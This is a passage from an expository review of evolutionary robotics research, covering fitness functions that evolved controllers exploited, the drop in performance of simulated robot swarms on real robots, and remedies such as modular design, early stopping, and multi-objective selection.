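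The ANNs, which climbed correctly and switched once, may have stalled for another reason. After the first switch, a controller has to evolve to go down again, and the third function gave almost no reward for this. A controller that stays at the top scores 99.99, and one that descends and stops just before the lower threshold scores 100.01. When the chance of reproducing is proportional to the score, this difference of 0.02 per cent affects practically nothing except which single controller survives as the best. Under the fourth function, the difference is about 4.5 per cent. The small terms that produce the 0.02 per cent difference matter a lot before the first switch, because they are the only points available then. Schmickl and colleagues added these terms to guide early evolution, but the terms did so only up to the first switch.

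These are calculations for an idealised row, and nobody has tested them by changing the weights or the selection method. They suggest that the repairs failed for different reasons. The cumulative reward gave the wrong behaviour the highest score. The others scored the right behaviour highest, but only slightly above blind sweeping, and gave little reward for the steps that lead to the right behaviour.

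Each repair addressed the exploit that the researchers had just seen. Flipping the gradient addressed trajectories memorised for one direction, and rewarding switches addressed waiting. None was designed to find out which other behaviours would score well under the new function. In a world this small, scoring a handful of simple behaviours by hand takes a few minutes, and doing so would have revealed both the waiting and the sweeping before any run began.

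Schmickl and colleagues plot the scores by generation but show the behaviour of only the best final controllers, so it is harder to say whether score and behaviour diverged during the runs. The controllers never switched properly in response to their sensors, so they could not have evolved the complete behaviour and then lost it.

### Whether the controllers lacked modules

Schmickl and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the structure of the controllers. They think the task needs one module for climbing, one for descending and a switch between them, and that ordinary evolution does not build such modules. They suspect that evolving to descend "destroys" the connections that made the network climb. They also see a chicken-and-egg problem, because the switch and the two movements are useless without each other.

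The 2016 preprint offers the first of these points as speculation in its discussion, but its abstract claims that any other evolutionary method will also fail unless it favours modularity and protects abilities already evolved. The journal version, *Wankelmut* (2021), keeps this claim as a conclusion and adds that such protection would require knowing the solution in advance, which would defeat the purpose of evolving a controller from scratch.

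The modularity explanation does not account for the cumulative reward. A perfectly modular controller that switched at every threshold would have scored lower than one that waited (17 points against 226 in the example), so selection would have removed the modules even if they had evolved.

For the functions that counted switches, the most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which Schmickl and colleagues started evolution from a hand-built network that switched correctly but turned late in one of the gradients. Evolution removed the delay and produced optimal behaviour. The ANN could therefore represent the solution, and selection could keep and improve it, so the runs from random weights failed because they never reached it.

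The same experiment also counts against part of the explanation. Evolution kept the hand-built network's abilities even though nothing protected them from mutation. Schmickl and colleagues say that evolution "flattened" the network by adding connections between its parts, so the best controller was less modular than the hand-built one. Modules may still help a search find the behaviour, but the behaviour evidently doesn't depend on keeping them separate.

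Only these seeded runs produced near-optimal switching, and only under the functions that counted switches. The seeded run under the cumulative reward also began with a working controller, but it did not end with near-optimal switching. The derivation predicts this, since any mutation that made the agent wait below the threshold would have raised its score enormously. If such mutations caused the failure, this was strong divergence, in which the score rises while an existing ability disappears. Confirming this would require counting the switches made by the best controller in each generation.

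The journal published three referees' reports on *Wankelmut*, and two objected to its modularity argument. The first reviewer found too little evidence that the task needs modular networks, and noted that the researchers could have tested this with the modularity-promoting algorithms they cite. The third asked for a scientific conclusion instead of speculation about destroyed connections. Both objections seem right. To show that learning to descend destroys the ability to climb, the researchers would need to find controllers that could climb and track their descendants as they lost that ability, but they report no such analysis.

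The first reviewer also disliked the term "cheap trick" and argued that if such a solution is wrong, something is missing from the experimental design. The arithmetic of the cumulative reward supports this argument. The second and third reviewers noted that the submission was nearly identical to the 2016 preprint, and the second added that the results were the same, so the two versions count as one body of evidence.

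The task also probably does not need separate climbing and descending parts. Schmickl and colleagues describe a simpler solution, in which the agent picks its first direction from the sensors, keeps going until the readings are extreme, and then reverses. This needs one bit of memory for the current direction and no separate module for climbing or descending. It works in both gradients and in the landscape with a peak in the middle.

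With the ANNs' activation function, a neuron that feeds back to itself with a weight above 0.2 can hold one of two states indefinitely if nothing else disturbs it. Three neurons had a connection to themselves, and the starting weights were random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so about two thirds of the random networks would have contained at least one neuron that could serve as the memory. It is harder to connect that neuron to the sensors so that it changes state at both ends of the row and nowhere in between.

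Evolution did not find this simpler solution either, so the difficulty of combining two opposite modules can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for the general claim also comes from a single evolutionary algorithm, which used one selection method and no recombination. A fairer test would compare ordinary evolution with a method that promotes modules, using a score on which blind sweeping does badly. If only the second method succeeded, the modularity explanation would be better supported.

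## Robot swarms that improved in simulation and worsened in reality

The Wankelmut runs that began with random controllers could not show strong divergence, because they had no good behaviour to lose. In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) looked for strong divergence in controllers that did their task to some extent. They evolved controllers for a swarm of twenty robots in simulation and tested the best ones on physical robots at four stages. Between the last two stages, the score rose in simulation but fell on the physical robots.

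### Twenty robots and two black circles

The robots were e-pucks, two-wheeled machines 7 cm across. They started at random positions in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres, which had a grey floor with two black circles of 35 cm radius. They had 240 seconds to gather on one of the circles, and it did not matter which. If Na and Nb are the numbers of robots on the two circles at the end and N is the size of the swarm, the score is

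F = max(Na, Nb) / N.

A swarm of 20 robots with 12 on one circle and 5 on the other scores 12/20, or 0.6. An even split scores at most 0.5. Each circle covers about 8 per cent of the floor, so a swarm scattered at random would score about 0.11.

All twenty robots ran the same neural network, which connected 24 inputs directly to the two wheel speeds and had 50 adjustable parameters. Eight inputs came from proximity sensors, eight from light sensors and three from floor sensors. The remaining five summarised the positions of other robots within 70 cm.

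In each generation, the evolutionary algorithm, EvoStick, tested 100 networks ten times each in a simulator, kept the best 20 unchanged and replaced the other 80 with mutated copies of those 20. Birattari and colleagues ran it 30 times for 256 generations. They saved the best network from each run at generations 4, 16, 64 and 256, after 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 simulated trials respectively.

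They then tested each of the 120 saved networks once in simulation and once on the robots. A tracking system automatically calculated F for the physical trials and steered the robots to new random starting positions. The physical trials took eight hours in total, while the 7.68 million simulated trials used for evolution add up to more than 58 years of simulated time.

### The two curves

Birattari and colleagues plot the average score at each stage, in simulation and on real robots. Both scores rise at first, but between generations 64 and 256 the simulated score keeps rising while the real score falls. The real score therefore seems to have been highest at generation 64, but the true peak could lie anywhere from generation 16 to 256 because no other generations in that range were measured.

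They used a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the changes were due to chance. For each of the 30 runs, they took the difference between the scores at generations 64 and 256. The test ranks these differences by size and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. The rise in simulation and the fall in reality were both significant at the 95 per cent level. This supports the direction of the changes but does not measure their size.

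The paper does not say whether the researchers chose this pair of stages before they saw the curves. There were three pairs of neighbouring stages to choose from, so if the real score had not changed at all, the chance of a significant fall in at least one pair would be up to 15 per cent instead of 5. This is a small worry, because the last pair is the obvious one to test for an effect expected late in the search. The paper also doesn't mention randomising the order of the physical trials. If the networks from generation 256 had all run last, wear on the robots could by itself have lowered the real score.

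### One formula measured in two places

The same formula, F, was used in both tests, so a simulated swarm and a real one each earned 0.6 for having twelve robots on one circle. The designers of the box-pushers and the Wankelmut agents, by contrast, had written formulas that rewarded the wrong thing. Here the simulated score was the proxy and the score on physical robots served as the measure of the intended behaviour, and rewriting F would not have removed the difference between the two.

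Birattari and colleagues named this pattern overdesign, meaning that the real score goes down as the search continues. Overdesign is more specific than the reality gap. A controller that scores 0.8 in simulation and 0.5 on robots shows a gap, but we can't tell from those two scores whether more evolution would help or harm the real swarm.

The gap could also have widened while the real score stayed level, which would have been weak divergence. Because the real score fell, later changes must have damaged something that worked on the robots. For example, a mutation might raise the simulated score by 0.05 through some peculiarity of the simulator and lower the real score by 0.03. Selection in simulation would keep this mutation because it uses only the simulated score. Birattari and colleagues do not describe how the swarms from generations 64 and 256 moved, so it is unknown what the later networks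 had lost.

### Overfitting to a simulator

The researchers had expected this result because of an analogy with machine learning. In supervised learning, a program fits a function to examples with known answers, called the training set, and then has to predict the answers for new examples, the test set. If someone repeats the fitting with many different training sets, the average squared error of the predictions splits into two parts (leaving aside noise in the answers themselves):

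error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions differ from one training set to another. In this invented example, the true answer is 10 and three kinds of model each make four predictions, one per training set.

| Model | Predictions | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
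| Medium | 8, 11, 8, 11 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Flexible | 6, 14, 7, 13 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The simple model can't represent the truth, so it is wrong in the same way each time. The flexible model is right on average, but it fits the noise in each training set, so it misses by a lot every time. The medium model does best. Training a model of fixed size for longer has a similar effect. Training error keeps falling, while test error falls and then rises as the model overfits.

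In Birattari and colleagues' analogy, the simulator is the training set and reality is the test set. If the analogy holds, the simulated score should keep rising as evolution goes on, while the real score peaks and then declines. The same should happen if the controllers can express a wider range of behaviour and the length of the search stays the same. The 2016 experiment tested only the effect of longer evolution.

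Birattari had already seen a similar effect in work without robots. He tuned a search algorithm on one instance of the quadratic assignment problem, which asks how to place facilities at given sites at the lowest cost, and tested it on another instance. Past a certain point, further tuning kept lowering the cost on the first instance but began to raise it on the second.

The analogy with overfitting is imperfect because training and test examples usually come from the same source, whereas reality differs systematically from a simulator. More examples can improve a program that overfits, but another million trials in the same simulator would not supply the missing information about reality. A simpler explanation of the results could therefore be that reality is more complicated than the simulator.

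In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari tested that explanation without robots. They evolved controllers on one simulator model and tested them on another, which they called a pseudo-reality. Scores dropped even though the second model was no more complex than the first. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* also used a pseudo-reality, and its two models differed only in their noise, which went from 0.05 to 0.90 on the light sensors, for instance, and from 0.05 to 0.15 on the wheels. A difference between the two models is therefore enough on its own to cause a drop, as the overfitting account predicts. These experiments concern the size of the drop, though, not the rise and fall of the real score over a run.

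### Controllers assembled from modules

If flexible controllers overfit the simulator, restricting what they can do should help. The same Brussels laboratory, IRIDIA, developed a design method called Chocolate for this purpose. Chocolate assembles each controller from twelve modules, which programmers wrote in advance and reuse unchanged for every mission, instead of evolving a network. Six modules are behaviours: explore, stop, go towards the light, go away from it, approach other robots and move away from them. The other six are conditions, such as the floor under the robot being black. A controller has up to four behaviours and switches between them when a condition is met. The search chooses the modules, connects them and tunes a few numerical parameters.

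A foraging mission gives an example of behaviour that this restriction rules out. In *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, twenty e-pucks had to travel back and forth between food patches and a nest with a lamp behind it. Chocolate's robots mostly wandered until they found food, then drove towards the light. In simulation, EvoStick's networks drove the robots in circles that passed through a food patch and the nest. On the physical robots, the circles were much smaller, and the robots clustered near the light.

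Simple geometry suggests why circling is sensitive to small motor errors. A robot with wheels 5 cm apart, one turning at 10 cm/s and the other at 11 cm/s, drives a circle of about 52 cm radius. If the faster wheel runs 3 per cent too fast, the radius shrinks to about 40 cm and the robot may miss the food. A robot that steers by the light corrects such errors as it goes. None of Chocolate's modules drives in a circle of fixed size, so the search can't select a circle that happens to fit the simulated arena.

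*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) made a much broader comparison. It tested EvoStick, eight versions of three more advanced evolutionary methods, Chocolate, and a random walk in which robots drove straight until they met an obstacle and then turned for a random time. Twenty e-pucks performed five missions, including foraging, gathering and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each design method produced ten controllers per mission, using 200,000 simulated trials for each, for a total of 450 evolved networks and 50 modular controllers.

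In simulation, every design method did significantly better than the random walk, and the networks scored about as well as Chocolate's controllers, sometimes better. On the robots, all nine network methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk, and the differences among the nine disappeared. The random walk scored about the same in both settings. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator was reasonably faithful, but the check is limited because random wandering depends on very little of what a simulator must reproduce accurately.

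Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, measured the drop, the percentage of its simulated score that a swarm lost in reality, for EvoStick and Chocolate in two missions. To find out whether a better simulator would help, they ran both design methods on the usual simulation model and on a second one that had predicted real scores more accurately. They then tested all 80 controllers on robots.

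| Method | Model used for design | Average drop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | Usual | 81% | 74–88% |
| EvoStick | Second | 86% | 80–92% |
| Chocolate | Usual | 29% | 20–38% |
| Chocolate | Second | 25% | 13–37% |

Evolving controllers on the second model brought no improvement. It had predicted real performance better for controllers evolved without it, but once evolution selected on its scores, the new networks overfitted it as badly as other networks had overfitted the usual model.

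Ligot and Birattari also collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, about half of them evolved networks. For half of the evolved networks, the simulated score was at least about six times the real one. Modular controllers typically missed their simulated score by about a third, and human-designed controllers by slightly less. The human designers had used the same simulator, so the simulator alone does not explain the evolved networks' large drops.

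These results strongly support modular design for this robot and these missions. They are weaker evidence for the bias-variance explanation, because Chocolate differs from EvoStick in more than flexibility. Chocolate uses a different search algorithm, its controllers store which behaviour is active, and experienced roboticists wrote its modules. Any of these differences could explain part of its advantage.

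Two of the advanced network methods allow a cleaner comparison because each came in two versions. One had 50 weights, and the other had a hidden layer and, by my count of the connections described, 353 weights.

If flexibility caused the drop, the larger networks should have done worse on the robots, but Hasselmann and colleagues found no such difference. All the networks did little better than a random walk, however, which may have hidden any difference. *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity for morphology-in-the-loop flapping wing design* (2019) gives another reason for caution about blaming flexibility. It reports that the gap between simulation and reality for evolved wing designs did not consistently grow with complexity.

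Moving controllers between robots is another test of the overfitting account, because a network fitted closely to a simulated e-puck should also do badly on a different robot. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) used the e-puck and the Mercator, a robot about three times as large with equivalent sensors and wheels. They scaled the arenas to match and produced 120 controllers with EvoStick and Chocolate for three missions.

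In simulation, EvoStick's controllers did better than Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for but worse after a transfer to the other robot. With physical robots, both methods' controllers lost performance after the transfer, and Chocolate's again transferred better. These results fit the overfitting account. Unexpectedly, EvoStick's controllers for physical Mercators did better than its controllers for physical e-pucks, although the laboratory had developed the method for e-pucks. The size of the gap therefore depends on the robot as well as the design method. Kegeleirs and colleagues call the study preliminary, and each swarm had only three robots.

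### A single curve

None of these later experiments repeats the 2016 measurement. Hasselmann and colleagues tested each network only at the end of its run, so their results show a large gap between simulated and real scores but not whether the real score had once been higher. For EvoStick, 200,000 trials amount to 200 generations, a point at which the 2016 curve was falling. Shorter runs might have produced better swarms, but Hasselmann and colleagues did not try any. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* compared three lengths of search, up to 50,000 trials, but tested its controllers in a second simulator instead of on robots.

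Nobody appears to have reproduced the curve, on this mission or any other. Birattari and colleagues called their results preliminary because they had tested only one design method on one task, and they asked for experiments with more of both. Ligot (2023), in a doctoral thesis from the same university, describes the literature on automatically designed swarms as mostly feasibility studies with little systematic comparison, which may help explain the lack of replication. Nearly all the evidence on swarms described so far comes from one laboratory, which developed both Chocolate and EvoStick, the method it is compared with.

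Evolved swarm controllers can also work well outside the simulator. Christensen (2016), in *Unleashing the potential of evolutionary swarm robotics*, reports a successful transfer to a swarm of robots on open water. According to Birattari and colleagues, ten robots returned to a base, spread out, clustered and monitored an area on a 330-metre stretch of water beside the Tagus in Lisbon. Hasselmann and colleagues found that real behaviour differed more from simulation where robots crowded together, so the open water may have helped. The success shows that a large drop in performance is not inevitable, though the controllers' real performance may still have peaked earlier in their evolution.

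### Stopping early

If real performance peaks partway through a run, the designer can use the network from that stage. Machine learning researchers have long used this remedy, called early stopping. They measure the error on examples held back from training and stop training when that error starts to rise.

For robots, the equivalent check is a physical trial. The designer saves networks at intervals, runs each on the real swarm several times and keeps the best. Because those trials were used to choose the network, the designer needs new ones for an unbiased estimate of its performance. All these trials take much of the time that simulation was meant to save.

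The evidence for early stopping is the 2016 curve, in which networks from generation 64 did better on robots than those from generation 256. But the researchers used the same data to locate the peak. A proper test would require choosing a stopping point from one set of runs and applying it to new runs, which Birattari and colleagues did not do. Hasselmann and colleagues consider early stopping promising but say it needs more research before it becomes a reliable method.

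Early stopping also can't remove the gap that exists at the peak. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* used EvoStick on a similar gathering mission with the same formula, but allowed only 50,000 trials, or 50 generations, slightly before the best stage in the 2016 experiment. EvoStick still came first in simulation and last on the robots. The simulated robots followed the edge of the arena and then turned towards others already on a black circle. The physical robots tended to stay near the edge, and those that did find a circle soon left it. The comparison is rough, because these trials lasted 120 seconds instead of 240 and the circles were slightly smaller, but it suggests that stopping at the right time would not be enough to bring EvoStick level with modular design.

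Ligot and Birattari propose using a second simulator to decide when to stop, which would avoid most of the physical trials. They have not tested this, and their own figures are discouraging. When they compared two controllers from the same family of design methods, the second simulator correctly predicted which would perform better in reality only 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. For controllers from different families, it was right 67 per cent of the time. Early stopping compares networks from a single run, which are at least as closely related as controllers from the same family. The prediction might still work if real performance changes a lot during the run.

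### Randomising what the controller should ignore

Nick Jakobi's minimal simulations aim to prevent overfitting during evolution. The designer lists the few features of the world that the behaviour needs, such as how a wall affects a proximity sensor. The simulator models these roughly and varies them a little from trial to trial, so that controllers have to tolerate modelling errors. It varies all other features widely, so that controllers can't rely on them. Each trial therefore runs in a slightly different simulator. In the overfitting analogy, this enlarges the training set in a way that running more trials in one simulator would not.

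Jakobi demonstrated the method on two robots. A Khepera carried out a simple memory task, and a robot with a camera learned to tell a triangle from a square under very variable lighting. In both cases, controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked in reality. Each experiment used one robot and a task simple enough for a designer to list what mattered.

The swarm results are weaker evidence against randomisation than they seem. All the methods that Hasselmann and colleagues tested used noise in the simulator and random starting positions, which is much less randomisation than Jakobi's method requires. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, since none of the network methods deliberately restricted what a controller could do. They think simulated and real swarms probably moved differently because of friction and small variations between the real robots.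 The simulated robots were identical, and they slid along walls and past one another where real ones got stuck. The comparison did not include a minimal simulation, which would have made contact slippery in some trials and sticky in others, and given each robot slightly different wheels and sensors.

Hasselmann and colleagues object to adjusting a simulator after watching controllers fail, because the correction may work only for the methods and missions that revealed the problem. A minimal simulation avoids this only if the designer knows in advance which features the behaviour needs. That is hard to know in a swarm, where the behaviour depends on many encounters between robots. If the designer randomises a feature that the task requires, evolution may find no solution.

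A related approach makes the simulated robots less capable than the real ones, so the real robots should be able to do whatever works in simulation. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposed this for swarms, and *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) applied it to eight small robots that cost about $80 each. The researchers measure the real robots first, build a simple simulator from the measurements, and revise it after physical trials. This work aims to get behaviours to transfer at all, and it does not establish whether a longer search would make the transfer worse.

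### Selecting for transfer

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux made transfer to reality part of what evolution selects for. Their transferability approach gives each controller two scores, its fitness in simulation and an estimate of how closely its real behaviour will match its simulated behaviour. Selection favours controllers with a good trade-off between the two. The program occasionally tests a controller on a physical robot and measures the mismatch. It uses these measurements to estimate the mismatch for the many controllers that never run on a robot.

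The second score would be useless by itself, so the method also has to reward doing the task. A robot that stands still behaves the same way in simulation and reality, and the random walk in Hasselmann and colleagues' comparison transferred almost perfectly while achieving very little.

Koos and colleagues tested the transferability approach on a navigation task with an e-puck and on a four-legged walking robot. In each case, they found controllers that worked well on the physical robot after about ten physical trials. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for early stopping, but it comes from single robots. In 2021, Hasselmann and colleagues knew of no use of the approach in swarm robotics. They point out that it requires physical trials during evolution, so the designer can't complete the search in simulation. Ligot and Birattari suggest that a second simulator could replace some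 of those trials. Evolution could then overfit the second simulator, as it did in their own experiment as soon as selection used its scores.

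## What changes when the fitness function is changed

When robots exploited a score, their designers usually patched the score and started again, as in the Wankelmut task. A few researchers have instead kept the robot and task the same, evolved controllers under several scores, and judged them all by the same test. These comparisons help show which failures a different score avoids and what new problems it causes.

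### Two ways to classify a score

In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) sort scores into seven classes by how much the designer has to know about the solution in advance. The table gives an example of each for a robot that should drive round a corridor without hitting anything. The behavioural formula comes from Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment, and the other examples are invented. V is wheel speed, Δv is the difference in speed between the wheels, i is the highest proximity reading and D is the distance the robot covers.

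| Class | Prior knowledge | Example for obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | −Σ (motor command − human driver's command)² |
| Behavioural | High | V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i) |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | V at first, later V(1 − i) |
| Tailored | Moderate | D(1 − i) |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | D in an empty arena, later D among obstacles |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | D minus the D of a rival in the same arena |
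| Aggregate | Very low | 1 for a full lap without a collision, otherwise 0 |

A behavioural score measures how the robot acts, an aggregate score measures only what it achieves, and a tailored score combines the two. Nelson and colleagues point out that robots rewarded for turning whenever their front sensors are active learn to do that, which is not the same as learning to avoid obstacles. They favour aggregate scores for complex tasks, because the other two classes mostly optimise a strategy the designer already had in mind.

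Most researchers have used behavioural or tailored scores, which account for 34 of the 53 experiments in Nelson and colleagues' tables. Only 10 experiments used aggregate scores, and nine of those concerned walking, other locomotion or wing lift, where a random controller may well move a little and so score above zero.

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, place scores along three dimensions instead:

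- A functional score measures how the controller works inside, such as the rhythm it sends to a leg. A behavioural score measures the effects, such as the distance walked.
- An external score needs information that the robot can't measure itself, such as its exact distance from a wall. An internal score uses only the robot's own readings.
- An explicit score imposes many requirements, and an implicit score imposes few. The number of terms in the formula is a rough guide.

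The corridor formula is behavioural and internal in this scheme, and it became more implicit when Floreano and Mondada dropped the straightness term. Floreano and Urzelai use "behavioural" very differently from Nelson and colleagues. Floreano and Urzelai give distance covered as an example of a behavioural measure, but Nelson and colleagues would call it aggregate because it ignores how the robot moved. From here on, "behavioural" has Nelson and colleagues' meaning.

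Floreano and Urzelai prefer implicit, internal scores, partly because a designer watching from outside may demand something that the robot's sensors can't support. They accept that such scores can miss the goal. One of their example scores, for a legged robot, adds motor activity to the reading from a belly sensor that detects whether the robot is off the floor. They say this score might well produce robots that dance without getting far.

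### One labyrinth and three scores

Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, gave a simulated Khepera the task of driving all the way round a labyrinth with a single looping path. They compared three scores:

- The sensor-based score multiplied speed, straightness and how evenly the walls on both sides activated the sensors, then subtracted points for collisions.
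- The behavioural score kept speed, straightness and the deduction for collisions, but no longer required the robot to stay in the middle.
- The outcome score was the percentage of the floor that the robot covered, counted in grid squares.

They also built three labyrinths, one with only right-angled turns, one with a dead end, and one with turns at various angles and passages of uneven width. They evolved controllers four times for each combination of score and labyrinth, with a population of 30 over 300 generations. They then tested the best network from each of the 36 runs four times in every labyrinth. They recorded only whether the robot completed the whole path, which none of the three scores measured directly.

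While developing the sensor-based score, Wales and colleagues found numerous loopholes that let robots score highly with simpler behaviour than intended, and they changed the formula after each one. Robots evolved with the final version rarely completed the path. Those trained in the right-angled labyrinth completed some tests in all three labyrinths, but one of the four networks accounted for all of these successes.

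With the behavioural score, only robots trained in the labyrinth with varied angles completed most of their tests, and they did well in all three labyrinths. Many of the others turned right round at a bend and drove back. Some of those trained among right angles then shuttled up and down one straight section. Turning round now and then does little to lower the score of a robot that drives fast and straight, which explains this behaviour. The corridor formula has the same gap, since it doesn't measure progress either.

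Wales and colleagues suggest that a robot trained among right angles could turn by 90 or 180 degrees without using its sensors, whereas one trained among varied angles had to use them while turning. Changing the labyrinth therefore made up for something missing from the fitness function.

Robots also gamed the outcome score, even though it seems closest to the goal. The squares were 30 units wide and the robot 60, so a robot driving straight down a corridor missed some of the squares within its reach. If its centre had room to move across two columns of squares, a straight run would cover only half of them. Many robots weaved from side to side to collect more. Others clung to the walls, which slowed them so much that they didn't finish. As a group, the robots evolved with the outcome score were reliable in the right-angled labyrinth, but elsewhere they did little better than those evolved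 with the sensor-based score.

Wales and colleagues conclude that the behavioural score, combined with a reasonably complex labyrinth, works best. However, each combination had only four runs, and the advantage came from one training labyrinth. The outcome score might also have done better if it had measured progress along the corridor instead of counting squares, which would have removed the reward for weaving. Wales and colleagues add that a longer search with a larger population and a more complex labyrinth seemed to make robots evolved with the outcome score more robust.

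Divband Soorati and Hamann, in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), made a similar comparison using four of Nelson and colleagues' classes of score. They evolved simulated robots for several tasks, including obstacle avoidance and repeated returns to a goal, and compared the classes on how quickly each search converged and how well the best controllers could adapt. They conclude that putting more prior knowledge into the score can make a task easier. They also warn against comparing results from different studies without considering which class of score each one used, since an easy success may be due largely to what the designer already knew.

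Faster convergence does not show that the robots did what their designer wanted. In the labyrinth, the sensor-based score included the most prior knowledge, such as the assumption that a good robot stays in the middle, and the robots evolved with it seldom finished the path.

### Keeping the terms separate

When a score has several terms, the designer has to decide how to combine them. Trianni and López-Ibáñez, in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested what happens if the terms stay separate. They began with a simulated version of Floreano and Mondada's corridor and split its fitness formula into two objectives, each averaged over the trial: fast, straight driving, V(1 − √Δv), and clearance from walls, 1 − i.

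With two objectives, there is usually no single best controller. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The controllers that no other dominates form the trade-off front, also called the Pareto front. Multi-objective selection is designed to improve and spread out the whole front, and the designer picks a controller from it at the end.

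The invented figures below show how this differs from adding the terms. In the weighted sums, w is the weight on driving and 1 − w is the weight on clearance.

| Controller | Driving | Clearance | Product | Sum, w = 0.2 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Drives fast into walls | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | **0.82** |
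| Drives fast, turns on the spot | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.49** | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Follows a wall | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Drives clumsily | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Each of the three weighted sums ranks a different controller first, and two of those controllers are useless. The wall follower does not rank first at any value of w. Yet no other controller in the table beats it on both objectives, so multi-objective selection keeps it and removes only the clumsy driver.

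Trianni and López-Ibáñez ran each method twenty times and found much the same pattern. With a weight of 0.2 on driving, the search got stuck on robots that only kept away from walls. With 0.6 or 0.8, it mainly found robots that only drove fast. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 gave better compromises between the objectives.

Robots evolved with the original product for comparison did worse than its success on the real Khepera would suggest. They drove fast, and at every corner they spun quickly on the spot, always in the same direction. They lost no time selecting a direction, but where the path bends the other way, such a robot presumably keeps turning until it faces the way it came. The best robots all stayed in one part of the maze and covered less than 20 per cent of it, although they had enough time for the whole circuit.

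Floreano and Mondada's robots had earned their score under the same formula by driving full laps. The later experiment simulated a different robot and gave it a purely reactive network instead of one with feedback connections. Any of these changes may explain the different result. Since the formula did not change, the laps in Lausanne must have depended partly on the robot, its network or its corridor. Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe the spinning turn as optimal under the product score, so a better search would not have removed it. The spinning is proxy gaming if the robot was meant to cover the circuit.

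Multi-objective selection also produced these fast turners, but it often produced wall followers too, which drove more slowly and covered the maze well. The weighted sums produced wall followers only occasionally, even with the results for all five weights combined.

However, neither objective measured how much of the maze a robot covered. Multi-objective selection kept the wall followers because they offered a different trade-off. Trianni and López-Ibáñez recognised their value by measuring coverage afterwards. Choosing by the product at the end would have favoured the fast turners again.

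The front also included robots that exploited one objective completely. Some drove fast but could not avoid walls, and others avoided walls but went nowhere. Rebolledo and colleagues' jointless robots, which kept their battery charge by never moving, survived selection in the same way. Keeping the objectives separate stops such robots from crowding out all the others, but it also guarantees them a place on the front, so somebody has to sort through it.

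A second task, flocking, had no obvious single score. Ten simulated robots had to travel as a group, and the two objectives were how far the group's centre moved and how closely the robots stayed together. A weighted sum of the two did badly with equal weights, which a designer without prior knowledge would probably choose. Low weights on movement produced tightly packed groups that stood still, and some runs ended that way even with a weight of 0.8 on movement. With multi-objective selection, even the least successful runs produced groups that moved and stayed together reasonably well.

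These results favour multi-objective selection more clearly than earlier work did. Trianni and López-Ibáñez mention one previous comparison, by Capi, in which a robot had to stay near another robot and collect objects. Capi found no significant difference in performance between multi-objective and weighted search, although repeating the weighted search for each trade-off took more computing time.

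Spreading the search along a front also has a drawback. In the maze, multi-objective selection reached the best combinations of speed and clearance less often than selection on the product did. Trianni and López-Ibáñez accept that a single score is more powerful when a good one is available, and expect more generations to close the gap. Adding many more objectives would not help, because with enough conflicting objectives hardly any controller dominates another, so the front no longer narrows the choice.

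### Scoring only the outcome

Designers can also avoid choosing terms and weights by scoring only the result. Floreano and Urzelai did this with a Khepera robot that had to drive over a black patch to switch on a lamp, then go to a grey area beneath the lamp and stay there. The score was the fraction of 500 time steps that the robot spent on the grey area with the lamp on. The robot earned no points for finding the switch, avoiding walls or approaching the light. Nelson and colleagues list this sequence among the most complex behaviours anyone had evolved by 2008.

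*The value of information and the emergence of communication* measures fitness only by time spent on food. If it had added a bonus for signalling, robots could have earned the bonus by signalling when they had nothing to report, and the evolved signals would not have shown that communication was useful for finding food.

As in the charger-sharing task, all or nearly all early controllers may score zero. Researchers call this difficulty the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to carry scattered objects to a nest, where a random controller has almost no chance of delivering one.

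In an experiment by Trianni and López-Ibáñez, six robots had to switch off 18 beacons. A beacon switched off only when enough robots were within 25 cm of it at the same time, and the score was the fraction of beacons switched off. When a beacon needed two robots, some runs scored zero for many generations until the robots switched one off by chance, and the score then rose quickly. When a beacon needed three robots, most runs never began to improve.

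They then added a second objective, the average fraction of beacons that each robot visited. A robot can easily game this objective by touring the beacons without ever waiting for the others. But because the two objectives stayed separate, robots that did this could not displace robots that cooperated. With the second objective, every run on the three-robot task produced a satisfactory controller. On the two-robot task, it made no substantial difference to the number of beacons switched off.

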